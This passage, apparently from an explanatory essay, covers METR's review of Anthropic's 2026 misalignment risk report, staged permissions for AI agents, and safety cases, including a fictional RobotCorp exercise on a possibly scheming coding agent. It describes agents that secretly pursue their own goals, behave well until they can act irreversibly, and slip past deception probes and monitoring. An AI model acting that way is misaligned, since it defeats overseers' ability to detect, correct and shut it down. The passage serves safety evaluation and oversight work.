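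Anthropic's 2026 risk report argues more broadly that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed that claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

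METR's agreement rests mostly on the starting probability in the calculation above. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is low-risk whatever it intends, and no probe is needed to establish that. But this reason weakens as models become more capable, so the conclusion has to rest more on evidence about intentions and safeguards. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The miss rate may therefore be high, which would make a quiet result weaker evidence of low risk.

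METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The court in Semrau's case had objected to a test that the other side couldn't observe. Giving an outside reviewer access to unpublished results partly answers that objection, although Anthropic had put together the case that METR reviewed.

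### Permissions in steps

A developer can choose a level of supervision between full and none. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels for robots, from T0, where nothing supports a claim that the system is trustworthy, to T5, where it remains trustworthy while its developers change it in a controlled way. Each level is a stronger claim than the one below it about what the system can do, how safe it is, how well its parts work together, how good the evidence is and who can intervene. A claim holds only for a particular system, task and environment. After a significant change, such as new hardware or software, nobody may assume that the old evidence still applies. The levels are meant for comparing systems and planning their use, not for certifying them.

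The coding company could follow the same approach. It might first let the agent change the live product only where a person can undo the change within an hour, then allow larger changes, and leave payments and deletions until last. Each step would produce a record of how the agent behaves with real access, which the month in the sealed-off copy couldn't provide. A new version of the model would have to start again with fewer permissions. The plan's weakness is that an agent might behave well only until it can do something irreversible. Such an agent would have a perfect record at every earlier step, so the company would need another kind of evidence before granting the last permissions.

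Developers of safety-critical systems set out such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that supports a claim, such as "this agent is safe to deploy here", with reasons and data. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because people now review these documents under time pressure and an AI model may have written parts of them. They propose that the decision-maker also state in writing that they understand the system, its setting, the decision and the safety argument. The decision-maker would have to explain and challenge the argument, predict what would happen in new situations, and list what they don't understand.

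Barrett and colleagues also ask for a list of the argument's simplifications and why each is true enough for the decision. One such simplification, "the probe detects deception", may be true enough for deciding which transcripts a person should read but far from true enough for giving an agent the password to the payment system.

They tried their method on a case similar to the coding company's. A fictional firm, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants a general-purpose AI agent to write the robots' code. They considered the danger that the agent might be scheming, meaning secretly working towards a goal of its own. Starting from a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, they found that the method was usable and that applying it led them to change both the system and the argument. But they didn't try their tests of understanding on a real decision-maker.

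In the exercise, RobotCorp needs to know how the underlying model behaves, but Barrett and colleagues report that developers of the leading models don't currently give customers safety cases they could build on. A customer without access to the weights also can't run its own probe, so it would have to rely on the developer for both the readings and the safety argument.

RobotCorp's safety case relied partly on being able to shut the agent down if something went wrong. Barrett and colleagues raised three timing problems with this: responding to a detected problem takes time, the model may become more capable while the safety case is still in force, and some of the agent's code will already be in robots that customers have bought. RobotCorp can respond to an alarm by revoking the agent's permission to write more code, but it would still have to find and replace the code it had already shipped.
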